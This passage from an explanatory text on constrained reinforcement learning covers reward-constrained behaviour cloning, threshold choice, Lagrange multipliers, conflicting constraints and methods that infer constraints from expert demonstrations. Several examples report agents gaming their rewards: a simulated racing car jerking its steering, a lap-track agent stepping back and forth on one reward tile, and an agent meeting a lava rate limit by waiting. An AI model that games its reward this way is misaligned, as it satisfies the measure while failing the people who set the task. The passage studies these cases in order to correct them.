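So far, demonstrations have helped the agent to find the reward. A designer may instead want the expert's style and need the reward only to guarantee competence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Constrained Behavior Cloning*, therefore swap the objective and the constraint:

minimise the distance to the demonstrations subject to expected return ≥ R,

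where R is a minimum that the designer sets. An adjustable multiplier enforces the minimum. Their motivating case is a simulated racing car that earns rewards for speed and learns to jerk the steering wheel from side to side. The reward is plentiful here, but it leaves out what a passenger would care about.

In a grid experiment, a higher minimum made the agent leave the expert's route sooner to seek more reward. The agent could end at a goal worth 50 or one worth 100, and had to pass through one of two doors. The expert's demonstration used the lower door and ended at the goal worth 50. With a minimum of 80, the agent followed the demonstration through the lower door, left it six steps before the end and went to the goal worth 100. With a minimum of 60, it followed the demonstration for two more steps before turning off. With a minimum of 40, it copied the whole route and collected 50.

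If the minimum of 60 applied only to the average, the agent could also meet it by choosing at random, copying the demonstration in 80% of episodes and going to the better goal in the rest. Instead, it made the same detour every time, which a designer would probably prefer.

*Reward-Constrained Behavior Cloning* also compares this design with the usual one, which maximises return subject to a limit on the distance from the demonstrations. The task was to balance a pendulum on a cart at an off-centre spot that only the demonstration revealed. Minimising distance subject to a minimum return gave faster and steadier learning, even after the researchers reversed 50 of the recorded actions. With a double pendulum, it was the only method tested that reached the right spot. However, the researchers set the usual design's distance limit at 10⁻¹⁰, which allows only an almost exact copy, so a looser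 limit might have worked better.

On the racing car, the minimum-return design produced smooth steering at a slightly lower speed than training for reward alone. With a sparse reward, this design would depend heavily on the demonstrations. If copying them never leads to the reward, the multiplier keeps rising, but it multiplies a reward of zero and so doesn't help the agent find the reward.

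## Where do the limits come from, and what happens when several apply at once?

A designer who uses a constraint has to choose a measurement and a threshold instead of a penalty weight. Sometimes the threshold comes from outside. For example, the law sets speed limits, and an operator who can accept losing one rover in fifty trips has a crash limit of 2%. Other requirements, such as smooth robot movement, don't come with a number.

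### Choosing a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to train the agent without the constraint and measure its cost. Roy and colleagues mention a study from 2020 that chose its thresholds this way. If the unconstrained robot has a cost of 150 per episode, a threshold of 75 requires it to halve that cost, while a threshold of 200 has no effect. A second run that only minimises the cost gives the lower end of the range. If the lowest attainable cost is 40, no policy can meet a threshold of 30.

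Roy and colleagues avoid these trial runs by using only indicator costs. A limit on an indicator's total also limits how often the behaviour occurs, so the designer can write the threshold as a frequency. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, a total of at most 1 means the behaviour takes up at most 1% of the discounted time. In practice, Roy and colleagues drop the discounting and average the indicator over recent steps. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer swaps the ones and zeros. A requirement to look at a marker at least 90% of the time then becomes a limit of 10% on looking away.

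The effect of a frequency limit still depends on whether it counts unsafe steps as a share of all steps or per trip. An agent that takes two steps through lava on a trip of 100 steps spends 2% of its steps in lava. If it waits on safe ground for another 100 steps, the rate falls to 1%, although it has touched the lava the same number of times. A limit on lava steps per trip would prevent this.

After training, the designer can use the Lagrange multiplier to judge the limit, because it measures how fast the return would rise as the limit is loosened. For the rover with two routes, the multiplier settled at about 0.29 per hit, so raising the limit on the hit probability from 0.20 to 0.21 would raise the return by about 0.003.

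Sometimes the designer doesn't know a threshold's exact value. For example, a delivery robot may need enough charge for a return trip whose length varies. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies this kind of problem. One of its approaches adds a margin to the estimated threshold, so that a policy that meets the stricter threshold also meets the real one with high probability.

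### A multiplier that never stops growing

If a multiplier rises throughout training, either no policy can meet the limit or the learner hasn't found one that does, and the multiplier looks the same in both cases.

Roy and colleagues tested how a multiplier that keeps growing affects learning. In their simulated arena, they required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this requirement with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, the growing weight led to larger and larger changes to the policy. The critic's predictions became very inaccurate, and the agent's performance collapsed.

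Their remedy is to make the weights on the reward and the constraints add up to 1. Each constraint *k* has an adjustable number z_k, which rises while the agent breaks that constraint, and its multiplier is

λ_k = exp(z_k)/(exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

where *a*₀ plays the same role for the reward. A constraint can still outweigh the reward by any factor, because the ratio of their weights is exp(z_k − a₀). But no weight can exceed 1, so the changes to the policy stay moderate. In the same test, the multiplier and the critic's errors stayed bounded.

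With this method, if a constraint can't be met, its multiplier stays near 1, so the designer should also watch the measured frequency. To check whether the limit is attainable, the designer can train an agent on that cost alone. If this agent meets the limit, the difficulty is meeting it alongside the task or the other constraints. If it doesn't, the threshold may be too strict, although a better learner might still succeed.

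### Five constraints at once

The main experiments used the same arena, where the agent has to reach a goal. Roy and colleagues set five limits on the share of time that the agent could spend in certain ways:

- looking away from the marker: 10%
- off the ground: 40%
- in lava: 1%
- above the speed limit: 1%
- below the minimum energy level: 1%

They first trained an agent under each limit separately, for three million steps with five random seeds. The agents learned to stay within each limit and still reach the goal. The limit on jumping hardly slowed them down, while the limit on lava made the task much harder.

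Agents then trained for ten million steps with all five limits. An unconstrained agent quickly learned to reach the goal but broke every limit. The constrained agent met all five limits but failed at the task.

An agent can get stuck like this because it can meet every limit by staying on safe ground, facing the marker and recharging when necessary, while its first attempts to move towards the goal are likely to break one. This behaviour is feasible but far from optimal. The reward should in principle draw the agent away from it, but has little weight while the agent is still learning to meet the limits. If a constraint's *z* is 3 higher than *a*₀, the reward's weight is about 5% with one such constraint and 1% with five.

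Roy and colleagues solved this by making success a constraint too. The agent had to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes, so staying put no longer met every constraint. The multiplier for success then rose until the agent tried policies that broke other limits for a while. By the end of training, the agent reached the goal and met all five limits.

However, success is a sparse signal, while the main reward also includes a small bonus for approaching the goal. Roy and colleagues therefore give the main reward its own weight or the success constraint's multiplier, whichever is larger. If the reward's own weight is 0.01 and the success multiplier is 0.4, the reward gets a weight of 0.4. Once the agent succeeds often enough, the success multiplier falls and the reward returns to its own weight. The agent learned the task much faster with this change, which they call a *bootstrap constraint*.

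*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) had already defined task success as a minimum reward, with a multiplier that puts more weight on the reward until the agent reaches that minimum. It notes that methods that must start from a policy within the limits can't be used here, because an untrained agent doesn't reach the minimum.

Roy and colleagues also tried the full method on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels, lava and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. This test had four behavioural limits, with no speed limit this time, and required an 80% success rate. The agent completed the task and met the limits, but it needed up to 50 million steps. They did not report runs on this map without the bootstrap constraint, so the evidence for each part of the method comes from the arena. Unlike many agents, the arena agent also had the advantage of observing how often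 it had broken each limit in the current episode and how much time was left, so it could work out how much of each allowance remained.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves a bound on the number of samples needed, which grows in proportion to the number of constraints if the agent may miss each threshold by a small margin. In theory, five constraints would then take about five times as many samples as one, whereas the number of combinations to try in a grid search over penalty weights grows exponentially. But the bound doesn't cover deep networks that get stuck in a bad policy, as happened in the arena.

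### When the requirements contradict each other

No training method can help if no policy meets all the limits. This can easily happen when a safety limit is combined with a requirement to stay close to an expert. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, maximise return while keeping the states the agent visits close to those the expert visits. They point out that such an agent visits unsafe states about as often as the expert does, which may be more often than the safety limit allows.

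For example, an expert gardener might spend 50% of the time on a path, 30% on a lawn and 20% in a yard. The designer wants a robot to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from these shares, but also to spend at most 5% of its time on the lawn, which is newly sown. Cutting the lawn's share to 5% frees 25% of the time. The robot stays closest to the expert by dividing this equally between the path and the yard, but it is still about 0.31 away, so it cannot meet both limits, although it could easily meet either one alone.

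In a Lagrangian method, both multipliers would keep growing. ApproPO, the algorithm of Miryoosefi and colleagues, searches for the policy closest to the target set, so it would find a compromise if it kept training. If it gave the two violations equal weight, the robot would spend about 10% of its time on the lawn, at a distance of 0.24 from the expert. But this compromise depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the designer recorded lawn time in percent instead of as a fraction, each violation of the lawn limit would count a hundred times as much, and the robot would spend almost exactly 5% of its time there but end up farther from the expert.

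It is better for the designer to make this choice openly. They can allow a distance of 0.31 from the expert or let the robot spend 14% of its time on the lawn. If the lawn matters more, they can keep its limit and minimise the distance instead of capping it, which has a solution whenever the lawn limit is feasible by itself. They can also correct the target by removing the lawn from the expert's shares and rescaling the rest to 71% for the path and 29% for the yard. Miryoosefi and colleagues did something similar when they left the rocks out of the rover's coverage target.

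Ranking the requirements avoids thresholds but can create other conflicts. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order of priorities depend on where the agent is. A robot might prioritize speed in one area and quiet in the next, and the two policies could send it back and forth across the border forever. The paper's algorithm detects this by giving a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then computing the value of every state under the combined policy. A value of zero means the agent can never reach the goal from that state. With a model of the environment, a designer could similarly check whether a list of forbidden cells cuts the rover off from its goal.

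### Learning the constraint from an expert

Sometimes a designer knows the task but can't list everything the agent must avoid. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) try to recover the missing constraints from expert demonstrations. In their example, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges, and the lower one is quicker. In the real world there is a lion on the lower bridge, but the simulator doesn't include it. The expert gives up some reward by taking the upper bridge, which suggests that something is wrong with the lower one.

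The method assumes that the reward is known. It trains a network ζ(s, a) to estimate whether an action is allowed in a state, with values near 1 for allowed and near 0 for forbidden. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost, based on 1 − ζ, below a small budget.
2. Adjust the network to raise ζ for what the expert does and lower it for what the policy does.

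In the first round, nothing is forbidden and the policy takes the lower bridge. The expert never does, so the network lowers ζ there. The next policy takes the upper bridge, as the expert does, so ζ needs no further correction.

The budget can't be zero. The network's output is always strictly below 1, so every action has some cost, and no policy could meet a budget of zero.

The second step follows from a model of expert behavior in which the probability of an allowed trajectory τ is proportional to exp(βr(τ)), where r(τ) is its return and β measures how consistently the expert picks the best option. Forbidden trajectories have probability zero. Suppose β is 1 and the lower bridge has a return of 2, the upper bridge 1 and a long detour −3. If nothing is forbidden, the expert takes the upper bridge with probability 0.27, and the chance of doing so ten times in a row is about two in a million.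 If the lower bridge is forbidden, this chance rises to 83%. A ban therefore explains ten such demonstrations much better than no ban.

Banning the detour as well would raise the chance to 100%. In general, banning something the expert never did can only make the demonstrations more likely, so this criterion alone would favour banning everything else. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every ban. With a suitable penalty, it is worth banning the lower bridge but not the detour.

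The researchers tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which had to learn from an expert not to go too far backwards. Their method and an adapted imitation method both matched the expert. They then used the learned constraints to train two other robots, a simple point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. These robots reached the expert's level only with the constraints from the researchers' method. With the imitation method's constraints, they broke no rules but earned less reward than agents trained without constraints, apparently because those constraints forbade too much.

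The method can also correct a badly written reward. On a rectangular track, an agent was meant to drive laps and earned a reward each time it moved onto certain tiles. Without constraints, it stepped back and forth on one of these tiles. With constraints learned from an expert who drove laps, its performance matched the expert's. In this case, correcting the reward required knowing what the agent should do, but not describing the exploit.

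Anwar and colleagues note that their model of the expert holds only in environments without randomness. They also consider only hard constraints, which the expert never breaks. If the gardener regularly crosses the lawn, their method treats the lawn as allowed.

### Many constraints fit the same demonstrations

If an expert always avoids the lower bridge, the whole bridge may be forbidden, or only one plank, or the path leading to it. All three rules produce the same demonstrations. The demonstrations also provide little information about places the expert had no reason to visit.

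The penalty on bans selects one answer, but the smallest set of bans need not be the one the expert follows, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*. If the learned version forbids only one plank, an agent that can jump over it will meet the lion. Zhao and colleagues also find that the result is very sensitive to the size of the penalty.

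*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls constraints with a positive threshold "soft". These constraints are also ambiguous because halving both the cost and its threshold leaves the constraint unchanged, so the designer still has to choose a threshold.

Demonstrations of several tasks can narrow down the possible constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that learns a constraint from experts with different rewards. One task may give the expert no reason to cross a certain field, but if the field is the quickest route in another task, avoiding it suggests that it is off limits.

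Demonstrations may come from people with different preferences, which can be mistaken for constraints. For example, if one driver avoids motorways because they dislike them, motorways could appear to be forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups similar trajectories and learns separate reward weights for each group, but it learns a single set of constraints for everyone.

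ExICL, a method by Zhao and colleagues, returns several candidate constraints and lets the designer choose. Checking a candidate would normally mean training a new policy under it, which is too slow when there are many candidates. ExICL instead trains a diffusion model once on recorded behaviour. This model turns random noise into a trajectory step by step, and ExICL steers it towards trajectories with high reward and low cost under the candidate. If these trajectories match the expert's, ExICL keeps the candidate and searches for another that assigns different costs.

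On three mazes, policies based on ExICL's constraints reached the goal with almost no violations. On a simulated running robot, ExICL scored 5,298 before any violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings. On two other robots, the differences were small. These scores come from the constraints found under the strongest preference for few bans, so they don't show that every candidate is safe. The candidates led to visibly different behaviour, such as a walking robot that lifted its foot higher. To choose between them, the designer needs knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain. One option is to ask the expert about a situation where the candidates disagree.

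### Safe demonstrations only, or examples of what to avoid

Anwar and colleagues' method needs a simulator, and ExICL and ICSDICE need recordings of behaviour besides the expert's, which may include violations. CF-KKT, the method in Zhang, Chou and Chiu's *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), uses only safe demonstrations. It assumes that the expert's behaviour is the best the constraints allow. If another sequence of actions from the same state would earn more reward, counting what the agent could still safely earn afterwards, that sequence must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

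CF-KKT first learns from the demonstrations how the environment responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to short stretches of the expert's behaviour and predicts the results. If a changed version has a higher predicted return, the method treats it as an example of a constraint violation, so no real robot has to commit one. The method also uses the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum. If the expert could still gain by moving in some direction but doesn't, a constraint boundary probably lies there.

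We can infer from this argument that a higher-reward path breaks a constraint, but not at which step. CF-KKT raises the average predicted cost along the whole path, so it may also mark some harmless states as unsafe.

The researchers compared the methods on four mazes by how well the predicted unsafe region overlapped with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43, although ICSDICE had additional data. For every method, they counted the 15% of positions with the highest predicted cost as unsafe, so the scores measure whether a method ranked positions correctly, but not whether it found the right threshold. On five simulated robots, where the threshold was zero, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, though it earned less reward on some robots.

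The argument requires a nearly optimal expert and a known reward. Another experiment, using a related method, suggests how much this matters. The researchers supplied the form of the constraint and used the method to recover a single number from one demonstration. On one robot, the estimate was −2.98 and the true value was −3. On another, where the demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well, the estimate was −2.05.

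Examples of bad behaviour can be easier to collect than perfect demonstrations. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gives the example of recordings of drivers running red lights. The method starts with a small set of unsafe trajectories and a larger set that varies in safety, all with high returns. Without needing labels for individual steps, a network learns to predict costs whose total is usually higher for a trajectory from the unsafe set than for one from the larger set. The agent then imitates the larger set while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost.

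On six simulated tasks, OSIL was generally safer than the other imitation methods and kept a high return. In one task, the researchers varied the number of unsafe examples between 5 and 50. The agent became less safe with fewer examples, because they covered fewer kinds of bad behaviour. Burnwal and colleagues state the problem with a limit on cost, but their training rule doesn't use that limit. It only compares the agent's predicted cost with that of the recorded actions, so a designer who needed a particular violation rate would have to measure it after training.

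An agent can also learn safe behaviour without recovering the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, which estimates how much each state resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent earns the normal reward in familiar states and receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones, where the method also discourages it from predicting more future reward than in the most similar demonstrated state. Using 40 human demonstrations per task, none of which broke a constraint, they compared SafeQIL with VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints.

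| Task | Return, human | Return, no constraint | Return, VICRL | Return, SafeQIL | Cost, no constraint | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 11.4 | 27.5 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 49 | 63 | 34 |
| Point robot, circle | 24.3 | 58.8 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 392 | 5 | 29 |
| Car, buttons | 14.1 | 19.5 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 299 | 35 | 70 |
| Car, pushing | 7.5 | 1.5 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 245 | 56 | 57 |

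The circle task, where the agent just had to stay within boundaries, was the only one on which both methods did well. Both had higher returns than the human and far fewer violations than the unconstrained agent. On the goal task, VICRL broke the constraints more often than the unconstrained agent. On the two car tasks, both methods reduced violations but had negative returns, so they hardly did the task. SafeQIL's cost on the button task varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 73 around a mean of 70.

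According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent may fail to match the expert even when the learned constraint is correct, because Lagrangian training is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and the learning rate. When an agent trained on a learned constraint misbehaves, the designer should therefore check which states the constraint forbids before collecting more demonstrations.
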